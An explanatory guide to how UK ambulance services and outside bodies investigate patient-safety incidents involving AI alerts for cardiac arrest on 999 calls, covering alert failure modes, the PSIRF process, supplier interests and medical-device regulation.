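# Investigating incidents that involve AI alerts in an ambulance service

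## What does an AI alert do during an emergency call, and what counts as an incident?

Some ambulance services use or test software that analyses an emergency call in progress and warns the person answering it (the call handler) that the patient may be in cardiac arrest or have another critical illness. This warning, called an AI alert, appears on the call handler's screen. It is only advice, so the call handler may act on it, check it or ignore it. Meanwhile, the call handler has to work through a triage protocol, a script of questions with rules that turn the caller's answers into a priority and a set of instructions. If the patient comes to harm, the software, the call handler, the protocol or the way the service introduced the software may have contributed. To work out which of these did, an investigator first needs to know how a call should run.

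### One call, from pick-up to dispatch

A person who dials 999 in the UK first reaches a telephone operator, who asks which service they need and connects them. The ambulance call handler finds out where the patient is and asks a few questions, mainly whether the patient is awake and breathing, to catch the worst cases early. The handler then asks what has happened. Most UK services use one of two scripted protocols, NHS Pathways or the Medical Priority Dispatch System, and in both the next question depends on the last answer.

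The caller's answers lead to a code, which sets how quickly help should arrive. In England, a suspected cardiac arrest is in Category 1, where the standard is an average response of seven minutes. Category 2, which includes most suspected strokes and heart attacks, has an 18-minute standard. A dispatcher can send an ambulance before the call handler finishes the scripted questions.

All of this depends on what the caller says. The Scottish Ambulance Service's *Emergency Call Artificial Intelligence Pilot Trial*, a notice to the public, explains that patients' words do not always match how ill they are, and that distress makes the calls more difficult. If a cardiac arrest is given the wrong code as a result, the ambulance comes more slowly and nobody tells the caller to start cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR).

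Once the call handler suspects a cardiac arrest, the script moves on to resuscitation. The call handler tells the caller to lay the patient flat, put both hands on the centre of the chest and push hard, about twice a second. Anyone else present is sent to look for a defibrillator. Some services offer more help at this point. EEAST, the East of England ambulance service, has a desk of critical care paramedics who can send a link to the caller's phone and coach the caller by live video. The desk uses no AI, and its paramedics also can't help until someone has suspected the arrest.

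Listening software works alongside the script. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest public description of how it does this, based on a product from the Danish company Corti. One part of the system processes speech, and Corti has to train it for each language and dialect. A second part, trained on past calls that people had labelled, looks for signs of cardiac arrest. The call handler sees an alert when the model's score passes a set level, called the alert threshold. The system also adds cues from the conversation to the call history, next to the call handler's own notes.

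The alert is not timed to match the call handler's script. It may appear while the call handler is still confirming the address, or three questions after the caller has said that the patient is breathing. The call handler must then decide whether to go back to an earlier question.

### Why cardiac arrest

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood. The patient loses consciousness within seconds and stops breathing normally, but may gasp for some minutes, and a frightened caller can easily describe the gasps as breathing or snoring. Sujan and colleagues cite international evidence that call handlers miss around 25% of arrests. They also report that about 60,000 people a year in the UK have an arrest outside hospital, that ambulance services attempt to resuscitate some 28,000 of them, and that between 2.2% and 12% survive to leave hospital.

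The "quarter" depends on which arrests are counted. Slides from Region Hovedstaden, the health authority for the Copenhagen area, put the number of arrests there at about 1,300 a year. The caller has already recognised roughly 30% of these before speaking to anyone, and staff on the emergency line recognise about 73% of the rest. That leaves some 230 unrecognised, which is over a quarter of the arrests the caller had not recognised but under a fifth of all arrests. An alert could help only when the caller has not recognised the arrest.

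Speed matters as much as recognition. Survival can reach 50–70% when a patient is defibrillated within three to five minutes, according to the guidelines that Sujan and colleagues cite, and each minute of delay lowers the probability of survival by 10%. That 10% could mean a tenth of the remaining chance or ten percentage points. For a patient who starts with a 60% chance, a two-minute delay leaves about 49% on the first reading and 40% on the second. Either way, the figure is an average over many patients, so it cannot show that a particular patient would have lived.

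Cardiac arrest also suits the technology for two reasons that don't apply to vaguer conditions. The ambulance crew finds out within minutes whether the patient was in arrest, so a service can label its old recordings with some confidence. And the right response to a correct alert is almost always the same.

### Why the call handler keeps the decision

In the set-up that Sujan and colleagues studied, the call handler is responsible for the final decision, though they note that software could in principle decide alone. One reason against that is the risk of false alerts, which flag patients who do not have the condition. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that, in Danish research, Corti's software detected cardiac arrests faster than call handlers did but raised more false alarms. A call handler can check a suspected arrest by asking the caller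 to say "now" each time the patient takes a breath.

Graham Norton, who leads digital work for an alliance of northern English ambulance services, gives another reason in Thomas's *As ambulance leaders turn to technology*. When AI flags a concern on a hospital scan, a health professional usually looks at the scan afterwards. A 999 call has fewer safeguards, and staff cannot see the patient.

Alerts may have considerable influence even though the call handler has formal authority. In Seattle, Corti's software prompts call handlers to transfer callers with minor problems to a nurse line, and they can ignore the prompts without penalty. Beekman reports that the fire department's medical director nevertheless credited the prompts with driving a 50% rise in transfers, a figure the department later corrected to 32%. That is the department's own before-and-after account, without a comparison group.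 In the Copenhagen randomised trial, by contrast, alerts did not significantly improve call handlers' recognition of cardiac arrests. How much an alert sways people seems to vary with the place and the task, so investigators can infer little about its influence from the fact that the call handler had the final say.

### How alert and response can combine

In an invented call, a woman says that her husband has collapsed. Fifty seconds in, the call handler asks whether he is breathing, and she answers that he is snoring. The call handler follows the script and moves on to his medical history. At 1 minute 10 seconds, an alert for cardiac arrest appears. The call handler returns to the breathing question and recognises that the "snoring" is gasping caused by cardiac arrest. The first chest compression comes at 1 minute 50 seconds. In this example, the tool works as its makers intend. The table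 changes one detail of this call at a time.

| Combination | What happens on this call | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| No alert in a real case | The score never passes the threshold and the script carries on as if he were breathing | No CPR until someone notices, and perhaps a slower ambulance |
| Late alert | The alert appears at 3 minutes 30 seconds | More than two further minutes without compressions |
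| Correct alert dismissed | The call handler closes the alert because the wife has said he is snoring | The same delay as with no alert, but with a warning on record |
| False alert followed | He has only fainted, and the call handler starts CPR instructions and raises the priority | Needless compressions, and an ambulance that others may need |
| Correct alert followed, protocol delays action | The call handler accepts the alert at once, but the script demands further answers before it opens the CPR instructions | A delay that neither the alert nor the call handler caused |

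The first two rows are both missed cases, meaning real cases for which the software gave no alert or gave one too late to help. Whether an alert was too late depends on what the call handler already knew. For example, an alert at 3 minutes 30 seconds is harmless if compressions began at 2 minutes.

Some real calls will fit more than one row. An alert may come late, and then the call handler may dismiss it or a protocol may slow the response further. Some of these failures are also harder to notice than others. A dismissed alert can leave a trace in the system, but a missed case leaves nothing on the screen, and somebody has to compare the crew's findings with the call to discover it. A false alert may even delay care for a different patient, one who waited for the ambulance that went to the man who fainted, and the record of that patient's call would not mention an alert.

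### Incident and near miss

The NHS defines a patient safety incident as an unintended or unexpected event in care that harmed a patient or could have done. Omissions count, so both a missing alert and a wrong one can qualify. The definition also covers near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, because somebody caught the problem or the patient was lucky.

The definition does not make clear which missed arrests and false alerts count as incidents. If the software misses a cardiac arrest but the call handler recognises it with no time lost, that looks like a near miss, because a less experienced colleague, or one who took the silence for reassurance, might have carried on with the script. But every such tool misses some arrests even when it works as specified, and it raises false alerts that call handlers rightly dismiss. Logging all of these as incidents would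 give reviewers more cases than they could handle, while logging none would mean that the service learned of a software fault only after a death. A sensible minimum would be to review individually any missed arrest or false alert that changed what happened to a patient, and to count the others so that reviewers can spot a rise.

A bad outcome at a service that uses AI is not by itself an AI incident. The OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated summary linking the Seattle prompts to at least one wrongful-death lawsuit. The case appears to be Pamela Hogan's. She waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a transfer to the nurse line and was later found dead. Beekman dates that call to 2022, and the live prompts began in December 2023, so they cannot have contributed.

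### The Welsh ASSIST project

The research project ASSIST ("Assuring Safe Artificial Intelligence in Ambulance Service 999 Triaging") set out to ask ambulance staff how they would want such cases handled. According to a University of York profile of Nigel Rees, head of research at the Welsh Ambulance Service, the project began when he heard colleagues from Copenhagen present their work at a conference. Rees joined with Mark Sujan, a specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with each other. They planned to adapt Corti's software for Wales and find out what would be needed to call it safe there.

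The study protocol by Sujan and colleagues, two of whom worked for Corti, had two parts. One was a clinical safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It included tests in a simulated control room but none on live calls. The software would have to handle Welsh, which was a problem from the outset because few people report a cardiac arrest in Welsh, so there was little to train it on.

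The other half consisted of 15 to 20 telephone interviews with call handlers, paramedics, managers, IT staff, risk managers and educators. The interview guide covered working practices, decision-making, training, confidence in safety and readiness for adoption. It also included a topic called "incident investigation", which covered how interviewees thought services should investigate incidents involving AI.

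The project does not appear to have published the answers. The Health Research Authority's *ASSIST*, the official summary of the study, promised to share the lessons with ambulance services and regulators. The University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)*, the project's own page, confirms that the team carried out and analysed the interviews and used them to define the software's operating conditions and safety requirements. The papers and talks on that page run to May 2023 and deal with information governance, trust and safety assurance in general. None reports what staff said about investigating an incident. This is a pity, although the answers would have been limited because they came from one service and from people imagining a tool that their control room did not have.

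### Where such tools are in use in late 2026

As of December 2026, no UK ambulance service appears to have announced live AI alerts on its 999 calls. NHS services have trials on recorded calls. They also have a growing number of transcription tools, which write notes but do not give warnings about the patient.

On public evidence, Scotland has come closest to using AI alerts on live calls. Between April and August 2025, the Scottish Ambulance Service gave Corti copies of its call audio to train the model on how people in Scotland describe illness. Call handlers saw no alerts, and callers could opt out. The service promised a summary of findings but does not seem to have published one or started using the alerts on live calls since. The journal article *A need for national oversight in ambulance AI integration* lists work in Wales on detecting critical illness during emergency calls, but there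 is no public evidence that it has been used with real callers. The Welsh service has launched a virtual agent on its 111 website that asks people about their symptoms in a chat.

London's projects are different. HTN's *AI pilot outcomes and future initiatives at London Ambulance Service NHS Trust* describes a one-year pilot of note-taking software in the clinical hub and on ambulances, and a simulator that plays the caller so that trainee call handlers can practise. South East Coast ran a pilot of the same note-taking product for control-room clinicians, due to end in February 2026. SECAmb's *AI pilot aims to improve efficiency and patient care* names South Western as another tester and says that clinicians must check and approve each note. Thomas reports that Yorkshire is also testing transcription. An error in a transcript can still hurt someone, but in a different way from a missed cardiac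 arrest.

Examples of live alerts come from abroad. The best known is Copenhagen, where Corti says staff use its software in real time. Corti sells the software, its account is undated, and no recent public source confirms that the alerts still run. *Detecting out of hospital cardiac arrest using artificial intelligence*, a report by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA) and Corti, covers pilots of real-time detection in France and Italy under a partnership that began in 2018.

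Seattle is the clearest current example of live prompts. Its software listens to every medical call to find patients who may not need an ambulance quickly, and the medical director has said the next step is to turn it on for more serious calls. Opposition has grown since the Seattle Times revealed the practice in June. In September, FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026) reported that city officials were considering whether to track ambulance waits. In November, EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reported that a 2019 memo had warned of bias linked to accents, disabilities and race, and that experts wanted the city to suspend the tool until the city had completed a public evaluation. Boston has used Corti's software for quality checks on calls, and Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has an AI "co-pilot" on emergency calls, according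 to Beekman.

Headline figures on adoption don't show these differences. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported on 3 December that 42% of US emergency call centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI of any kind. The figure comes from a survey of 740 people who work in emergency communications. They thought call centres should first use AI for routine jobs such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

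The Welsh service also hopes to use AI at the scene to help paramedics interpret ECGs, the traces of the heart's electrical activity. *Når ambulancen kommer, lægger vi vores helbred i andres hænder* (Larsen, 2026) describes a Danish prototype that would help crews at the scene judge whether a patient needs to go to hospital.

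## Who investigates inside the ambulance service?

In England, an ambulance trust usually investigates its own incidents, following the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF), which ambulance services must use under the NHS Standard Contract. Coroners, regulators and national investigators may look into the same case separately. The trust normally starts first, and if its staff don't ask what the software did, later investigators may find it hard to establish.

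### What PSIRF replaced, and why it leaves out blame

Before PSIRF, trusts followed the 2015 Serious Incident Framework, which reserved full investigation for events above a threshold. Under South Central Ambulance Service's *Serious Incident Policy* (2022), a panel of assistant directors and senior clinical managers decided whether an event was a "serious incident" and, if it was, appointed an investigating manager. In *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, Louch, Macrae and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 studies of practice before PSIRF and found that investigators most often used root cause analysis, which works back from the harm to its underlying causes.

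PSIRF removed the threshold and moved trusts away from root cause analysis. NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2025) explains that, in practice, this method led to simple chains of cause and effect and failed to bring enough improvement. Investigators now look for several contributory factors (conditions or actions that made the incident more likely or its outcome worse) and how they affected one another. Any review done for this purpose is called a learning response.

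NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* (2022) also bars learning responses from apportioning blame, determining legal liability, judging whether the harm was preventable or identifying the cause of death. An early proposal, preserved in Healthcare Conferences UK's *The new patient safety incident response framework*, says these limits guard against "scope creep", because safety investigations were being pressed to settle questions that belong to courts, coroners and professional regulators. Another worry is that frightened staff keep quiet. In one study that Louch and colleagues include, people at three ambulance trusts described a history of poor reporting caused partly by fear of punishment, though they thought things had improved.

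Under the North West Ambulance Service's *Patient Safety Incident Response Policy* (2025), a learning response may not give "human error" as the cause of an event. The same reasoning ought to apply to software, since "the AI missed it", like "the call handler missed it", doesn't explain why the miss happened.

So a trust's team can establish that no alert appeared and try to explain why, but it can't rule on whether the patient would have lived with an earlier alert. Many families will care most about that question, and they have to take it elsewhere.

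Preventability still plays a small part in the process. NHS England requires a full investigation of any death that was more likely than not due to problems in care, so somebody has to make a rough judgement about cause before the investigation starts. That judgement is especially unreliable when an AI alert is involved, because at that stage nobody may know what the software did.

### From the staff report to the first review

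Suppose no alert appears in the invented call about the snoring husband, and the ambulance crew finds him in cardiac arrest. At NWAS, all staff and volunteers must record such an event on the trust's incident system, along with the level of harm they believe the patient suffered. A central team sorts the reports and sends each one to the relevant part of the service, which handles most of them itself. Cases that may need further action go to a weekly meeting, where the trust decides how to respond.

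The crew is more likely to file this report than the call handler, who may have finished the shift without hearing what happened. But the crew may not know that software was analysing the call. Their report will probably describe a cardiac arrest that was given the wrong priority, and nothing in it will point to an AI alert. A box on the incident form to record whether such a tool was in use would be a simple remedy, especially if the system filled it in automatically.

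At the East Midlands trust, EMAS, a group that includes senior clinicians meets twice a week to review cases in which a patient came to harm and the ambulance was delayed. The group checks whether the call handler categorised the 999 call correctly, whether dispatchers followed their protocols and which ambulances were available.

An AI alert would come up, if at all, during the check on categorisation, and even there it would be easy to overlook. The alert appears on a screen, so the call recording doesn't capture it. A reviewer hears the wife say "snoring" and the call handler carry on with the script, whether the software gave no alert or the call handler closed one. The call may even pass the check, because the code can be correct for the answers the wife gave. The group would need to ask separately whether the software was running, whether and when it gave an alert, and what the call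 handler did next.

The rule for selecting cases could also exclude some missed arrests. If the call handler puts the husband in Category 2 and the ambulance takes 16 minutes, it has met the 18-minute standard for that category. The response would not count as delayed, even though a correctly coded arrest would have been in the more urgent Category 1. A group that reviews only cases with both harm and a delay might never see this one. It would see such cases if it also reviewed every arrest that a crew found after a lower-priority call.

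### Choosing a learning response

NHS England's guide describes four main kinds of learning response, and they would tell a trust rather different things about an AI alert.

A swarm huddle takes place where the event happened, as soon as possible afterwards. In a control room, a colleague could ask the call handler during the same shift what the screen had shown. This is worth doing even when a longer investigation will follow, because a call handler who takes dozens more calls that week may forget the alert.

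An after action review is a guided discussion in which those involved compare what they expected to happen with what did happen, and draw lessons from the difference. With an AI alert, the expectation itself may have been wrong. For example, a call handler may have assumed that the software catches nearly every cardiac arrest, when its supplier never promised that. But the participants can't explain why the model's score stayed below the alert threshold.

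A multidisciplinary team review suits older events, or ones where staff recollections are hard to collect. A service might choose this method if it compared six months of crew records with its alert history and found a group of missed cardiac arrests.

A patient safety incident investigation (PSII) is the in-depth option, for a single incident or a cluster of them. It is probably the only one of the four that allows enough time to obtain the supplier's records and replay the call, that is, run the recording again through the software version and settings in use at the time.

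Trusts choose which incidents to investigate, apart from those covered by national requirements, such as deaths due to problems in care. NHS England advises them to concentrate on incidents whose contributory factors they don't yet understand. If a trust already understands a type of incident and is working on it, it may record a new case and speak to those affected without investigating further. AI alerts are new enough that the first serious cases at any trust deserve a PSII. A trust may later regard missed arrests as a known limitation of the tool. That could be reasonable until the supplier changes the model, after which the old explanation may no longer apply.

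Under its *Patient Safety Incident Response Plan* for 2025–27 (Rogers and Chase, 2025), South Central decides at daily meetings how to respond to incidents that individual services can manage. A Safety Review Panel handles those that involve "potential or actual avoidable harm" or match one of the trust's priorities. Most of the priorities concern decisions at the scene, such as leaving a patient with chest pain at home. They don't include AI or the recognition of cardiac arrest by phone.

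A missed cardiac arrest could still qualify under two of the headings. One is delays that contributed to harm, which the trust added in February 2026. The other is "emerging issues", meaning a sudden, unexplained rise in some type of event. A faulty software update could cause such a rise, but the panel would notice only if somebody was counting missed cases and false alerts.

Trusts now appear to lean towards the lighter methods. According to HSSIB's *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, a report by England's national health safety investigator, trusts now choose after action review for many incidents they would once have investigated. HSSIB interviewed only its own investigators and teachers, so the evidence is second-hand, though they hear from hundreds of NHS staff. The change may be sensible for most incidents, but when an incident involves an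 AI alert, it could mean that nobody requests the software's records.

### The report, the safety actions and the board

A learning response should normally take one to three months and no more than six. A PSII ends in a report on a national template. NWAS tells its investigators not to put recommendations in their reports, because recommendations lead people to settle on a solution too early. Investigators identify what needs to improve before working out "safety actions" with the teams concerned. For example, an investigation might find that call handlers cannot tell when the software has stopped working. The control room, the IT team and the supplier could then consider a status light, an audible warning or a check at the start of each shift. Each action needs an owner and a way to measure whether it works.

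The ambulance service can act on urgent risks before the report is finished. NHS England gives removing faulty equipment as an example of rapid action. For an AI tool, the equivalent might be to switch off the alerts or return to an earlier version, but switching them off could also harm patients if the tool was catching cardiac arrests that call handlers missed.

At South Central, a group under the chief nursing officer and chief medical officer approves completed investigations. At NWAS, a committee on quality and performance oversees the process for the board, which remains accountable. The integrated care board, which plans and funds local NHS services, does not have to approve the report. Under NHS England's *Patient safety incident response standards* (2022), people in these oversight roles should be able to challenge weak safety actions, such as asking staff to reflect on their conduct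 when the wider system needs attention.

A recent New Zealand case that did not involve AI shows how easily the follow-up to an incident can focus on individuals. St John's *Emergency Ambulance Service Reportable Events* (2026) covers a delayed response to a seriously ill patient. During two welfare checks while the patient waited, the caller did not hear the standard question about whether the patient's condition had changed. The service debriefed the call handler and provided education on the procedure, and it debriefed and supported the dispatcher. But St John also reviewed how it triages patients who have been lying on the floor for a long time, sent many more types of fall for a second clinical assessment, and revised the welfare-check procedure.

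St John's summary, under the heading "Root Cause Analysis", does not explain why the question was missed. The call handler may have been rushed, or the prompt may have been hard to see. The reason matters because education only helps if the person did not know what to do. For example, if a call handler dismisses a correct AI alert after a run of false ones, a refresher course on responding to alerts will not reduce the number of false alerts.

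### Who should be on the team

Under NHS England's standards, nobody involved in an incident may lead the learning response, and neither may their direct manager. The lead should be fairly senior, be trained in the method and work with a team where possible, bringing in subject experts where necessary. The standards don't specify which experts a case involving AI would need. The table lists a reasonable team for a full investigation.

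| Team member | What they contribute |
|---|---|
| Patient safety lead | Runs the investigation, keeps it to its purpose and brings conflicting accounts together |
| Clinical safety officer | Knows which dangers the trust foresaw when it introduced the software, from the hazard log, and which safeguards it promised |
| Medical device safety officer | Establishes whether the tool counts as a medical device, reports suspected faults and looks for similar reports from elsewhere |
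| Call-audit staff | Compare the recording with the triage protocol and with how colleagues handle similar calls |
| Human factors specialist | Examines how the alert looked, what else the call handler was doing and how people use the tool on an ordinary shift |
| Supplier's engineer | Retrieves the software's records, identifies the version and settings, and helps with a replay |
| Independent AI specialist | Checks the engineer's account and asks for what is missing |
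| Patient or family | Describe what was happening in the room and what they meant by their words, and add questions of their own |

A short after action review won't need all these people, but somebody should at least ask the clinical safety officer, the clinician responsible for the safety of the trust's health IT, whether the case matches a danger already on file. Trusts may not think to do this. Rogers and Chase record that South Central consulted the medication safety officer, the risk manager and many others on its incident priorities, but their lists include no clinical safety officer or medical device safety officer. Although those consultations were about a plan rather than an investigation, they suggest whom a patient safety team thinks to call.

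The call handler isn't on the team but is an essential witness, and should have paid time to take part. HSSIB reports that investigators under time pressure still rely on written statements, although PSIRF recommends interviews and discussions. A written statement is a poor way to learn about an alert because a call handler who saw nothing on the screen has no reason to mention it. An interviewer can ask what the handler thought the lack of a warning meant.

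In a full investigation, NHS England's standards entitle families to a named contact, a say in the questions and timetable, a chance to comment on the draft report, and an invitation to help develop the safety actions. The trust may turn down a family's request but must explain why. However, families can't ask about software they have never heard of. The standards also require trusts to fully inform those affected about what happened, and that should include telling them early on that an AI tool was analysing the call.

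A team with the right people may still lack the skills to do the analysis. By July 2025, 21,952 NHS staff had enrolled on HSSIB's introductory course in system-based investigation, and 6,598 had completed every module. HSSIB's interviewees said that most of the people they taught had no other training in the subject. The interviewees also saw investigators sort their findings into categories such as people, tasks and technology without examining how the findings were connected. In a case about an AI alert, most of what there is to find is in those connections, because the tool can affect a patient only through what the call handler does with it.

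### The supplier's interests and the trust's own

The best available evidence on how people expect such investigations to go comes from an intensive care unit. For *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022), Sujan, White and colleagues interviewed 26 people in 2019 about a hypothetical AI-based pump that would adjust a patient's insulin by itself. The interviewees were four former patients and 13 staff at one English hospital, and five technology developers and four regulators from outside it.

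Several interviewees thought that AI would make incidents easier to investigate because the system could log all data and actions. Investigators would then rely less on memories and incomplete notes. But some interviewees worried about how investigators would use this record. One developer expected clinicians to be held responsible almost by default unless they could prove otherwise. A nurse imagined explaining a death to a coroner and asking, "Is it good enough to say well the pump didn't tell me?"

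A call handler could say the same about a missed case. Their position may even be weaker than the nurse's, because the imagined pump could act alone, within limits, whereas the call handler formally makes every decision.

The interviewees also said that investigations would need AI experts and much closer involvement from manufacturers. They saw a risk in involving manufacturers, which want to find and fix faults but might also drag out an investigation to protect their reputation and sales. One developer said that companies would hand over test data if a case went to court, but that intellectual property could complicate this because training data may be very valuable. These are the expectations of a small group about a machine that none of them had used, so they don't show how often suppliers obstruct investigations. The study gives no example of a supplier doing so.

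Even so, the trust is in a weak position, because a learning response is not a court case and PSIRF places its duties on providers of NHS care. The trust therefore depends on the supplier's goodwill or on their contract. Delay also favours the supplier, because NHS England tells investigators to finish with what they have if an outside body can't provide information within six months or the agreed time, and to reopen the case later if necessary. A trust would do well to put access to records, a deadline for providing them and help with replays into the contract before the first live call.

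The engineer should supply and explain the data, but should not write the findings. When several organisations take part in a learning response, NHS England wants the one best placed to investigate to lead it, and capability is one of the tests. NHS England presumably had care providers in mind, but the supplier will nearly always be the most capable of investigating the model itself. The trust therefore needs to keep the lead and find independent expertise.

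The trust also has an interest in the result, because it chose and paid for the software and may have announced it to the press. The rule against leading an investigation into one's own incident covers the staff on the call and their direct managers, but it doesn't clearly cover the executive who championed the purchase or the project manager who set the alert threshold.

PSIRF also leaves much to the trust's judgement. When it was launched, Fowler's *A new approach to patient safety incident response* (2022) called this freedom one of its most exciting features. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Broken trust*, a report drawing on complaints about the NHS, broadly supports PSIRF but warns that trusts with poor cultures might use the flexibility to avoid investigations they should carry out.

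A trust may prefer to find a fault in the supplier's product if a family is likely to sue, or to find that the tool worked as specified if it has just extended the contract. The supplier would rather the problem lay in the control room. A finding that the call handler should have acted differently suits both organisations, and the call handler has the least power to contest it. PSIRF's ban on blame offers some protection, but a report can avoid the word "error" and still describe only what the call handler failed to do.

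Some trusts already involve outsiders. EEAST's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* describes two patient safety partners, local people who have experience of the ambulance service but are not employees, and who act as a "critical friend". They could well ask why a report includes so little about the software. They probably could not judge a log file, so a trust could borrow a clinical safety officer from another ambulance service or pay a university specialist to do that. The trust should also record at the start of the investigation who on the team helped buy or set up the tool.

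### Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland

PSIRF applies only in England. In Wales, regulations from 2011 bring complaints and incidents into one process, and an NHS body that investigates possible harm also considers whether it may be legally liable, a question that learning responses in England exclude. In Scotland, the most serious cases receive a "significant adverse event review" under a national framework from Healthcare Improvement Scotland.

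Northern Ireland still uses a threshold for serious adverse incidents. The Northern Ireland Ambulance Service's *Learning From Serious Adverse Incidents (SAIs) Policy and Procedure* (2024) lists the criteria, which include an unexpected or unexplained death and an unexpected serious risk to a patient. A Rapid Review Group meets weekly to decide which cases qualify, and the service must notify the regional health authorities within 72 hours. By then, an early check on whether the call handler's triage followed the protocol may already have started. Staff must also remove faulty equipment at once and keep it for inspection. This is simple enough for a broken defibrillator, but a supplier may be able to update listening software remotely before anyone has recorded which version was running.

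## Which outside bodies investigate, and what can each of them find out?

Several outside bodies have legal powers to demand evidence that an ambulance trust can get only by agreement or contract. Each uses these powers for its own purpose, such as checking a product or establishing how someone died, and most act only after they are told about a case. The table covers England.

| Who investigates | What starts it | What they try to establish | What they can get from the supplier | Main limits |
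|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | It learns of a serious incident that may involve its device | Whether the device is at fault and needs correcting | Everything, because it holds the data | It is examining its own product, and the legal duty covers medical devices only |
| MHRA, the medicines and devices regulator | A manufacturer's report, or a Yellow Card report from staff or the public | Whether the device is safe enough to stay in use | Information and documents, by legal notice if necessary | It has little to do with how the control room handled the call |
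| Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) | Its own choice of topic, or a direction from the Health Secretary | Why a risk exists across the health service | Documents and other evidence, which it can demand | It takes on few topics and doesn't settle individual cases |
| Care Quality Commission (CQC) | Signs that a care provider is unsafe | Whether the provider met its legal duties | Mainly the copies that the trust holds | It regulates care providers, and software companies are not care providers |
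| Coroner | A death that may be unnatural or has no known cause | Who died, and how, when and where | Documents and witnesses, by formal notice | Deaths only, with little hold over a company abroad |
| Professional regulator | A complaint about a registered professional | Whether that person is fit to practise | Information relevant to the complaint | Call handlers are not usually on a professional register |
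| Police | A suspected crime | Whether someone committed an offence | Almost anything, with a court's authority | Few incidents come near the criminal threshold |

### Does the law treat the tool as a medical device?

The manufacturer's reporting duty and the MHRA's powers depend on whether the AI product is a medical device. UK law classifies a product mainly by what its manufacturer intends it to do. Software intended to diagnose, monitor or treat a condition in an individual patient generally qualifies, and software for office work generally does not.

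The MHRA has recently set out which ambient voice tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical notes, count as medical devices. According to HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals*, the device rules do not cover tools meant only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review, but they do cover some other ambient voice products. So the note-taking software that several ambulance services have tested may well not be a medical device. An AI alert for cardiac arrest very probably is one, because it is meant to warn the call handler that a particular patient may have a life-threatening condition.

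One company can sell both kinds of product. HTN lists Corti among the suppliers on NHS England's register of ambient voice tools, and Corti also makes the emergency-call software used in Copenhagen and Seattle. If two such products shared a speech recogniser that misheard an accent, the company might have to report the resulting harm from one product but not the other.

It is harder to tell whether some tools count as medical devices. The Seattle prompts suggest that a caller might suit a nurse line, which is closer to sorting calls than to diagnosing a disease. The status of long-established software can also be unclear. James Titcombe, who runs the charity Patient Safety Watch, describes an HSSIB report that asked for clearer guidance on when electronic prescribing systems, which hospitals widely use, should count as devices. He says HSSIB was also concerned that trusts often have to assess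 complex digital safety issues themselves. An ambulance trust would be wise to obtain the manufacturer's written statement of intended purpose, and proof that the product is on the MHRA's register, before using it on live calls.

If the tool is not a medical device, its supplier must still meet the NHS standard DCB0129, which requires it to manage hazards and deal with safety incidents. But the supplier has no statutory deadline for telling the MHRA about a death, and the MHRA can't use its device powers to obtain the records.

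A model's status as a medical device also does not guarantee that an outside body examined it before the incident. In Great Britain, most standalone software has fallen into the lowest risk class, in which the manufacturer itself declares that the product meets the requirements.

### The manufacturer's report and the MHRA

New rules on how manufacturers monitor medical devices after sale came into force in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. A manufacturer must now report a serious incident to the MHRA within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. The manufacturer must then investigate and tell the MHRA about any corrective action, such as withdrawing a software version. A manufacturer based abroad, such as Corti, needs a UK representative to deal with the MHRA.

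These time limits start when the manufacturer learns of the event, which may be long after it happened. In the invented call about the snoring husband, suppose that no alert appears and he dies. The trust's reviewers first ask about the software on day 40 and contact the supplier the same day. The supplier can send its report on day 50 and still be on time, but the model may have been updated once or twice by then. A trust that wants a prompt investigation has to tell the supplier as soon as it suspects that the software played a part.

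The legal definition of a serious incident is fairly broad. It covers harm that a device causes indirectly, for example through a missing alert, as well as events that might have led to serious harm, mistakes that a device's design makes more likely, and gaps in the manufacturer's instructions. An incident could therefore qualify if the call handler overlooked a correct alert because it appeared in pale grey at the edge of the screen.

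It is less clear whether a single missed case qualifies. Suppose the supplier's documents give a detection rate of 85 in every 100 cardiac arrests. The supplier could argue that the husband was one of the expected 15, so the device performed as specified and there is nothing to report. That may be true, but a faulty update or a badly set threshold could also have caused the miss, and nobody can tell which without investigating. It would be safer to report the case first and decide afterwards whether it qualifies.

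Manufacturers must also report a significant rise in the number or severity of incidents, which could reveal a fault that looks like ordinary error in any single call. But the supplier can only notice such a rise if it knows how many real arrests its software missed. Only the ambulance service knows what its crews found, so the supplier and the trust depend on each other's data.

The MHRA can also hear about a case through its Yellow Card scheme, which takes reports from health staff, patients and families. Nobody has to prove that the device caused the harm to report a case. A medical device safety officer would normally send the trust's report, but a call handler or the patient's widow could send one too. In Scotland and Northern Ireland, staff report device problems to their own national centres.

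Few people may think of doing so. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an expert body that the MHRA set up to advise the government, asked for evidence on how reporting works. *AI in healthcare*, a summary of the responses by the law firm Browne Jacobson, reports that many clinicians don't know the Yellow Card scheme already covers AI devices. Staff who hear nothing back after reporting also have little reason to report the next case. The Commission discussed giving them better feedback, according to its *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes*.

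After a report, the MHRA typically expects the manufacturer to investigate, then reviews the results. If necessary, it can use the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 to suspend supply of a product, order a recall or serve a notice demanding information. It could use such a notice to obtain test results, version histories and complaints from other customers, which a single trust is unlikely to see.

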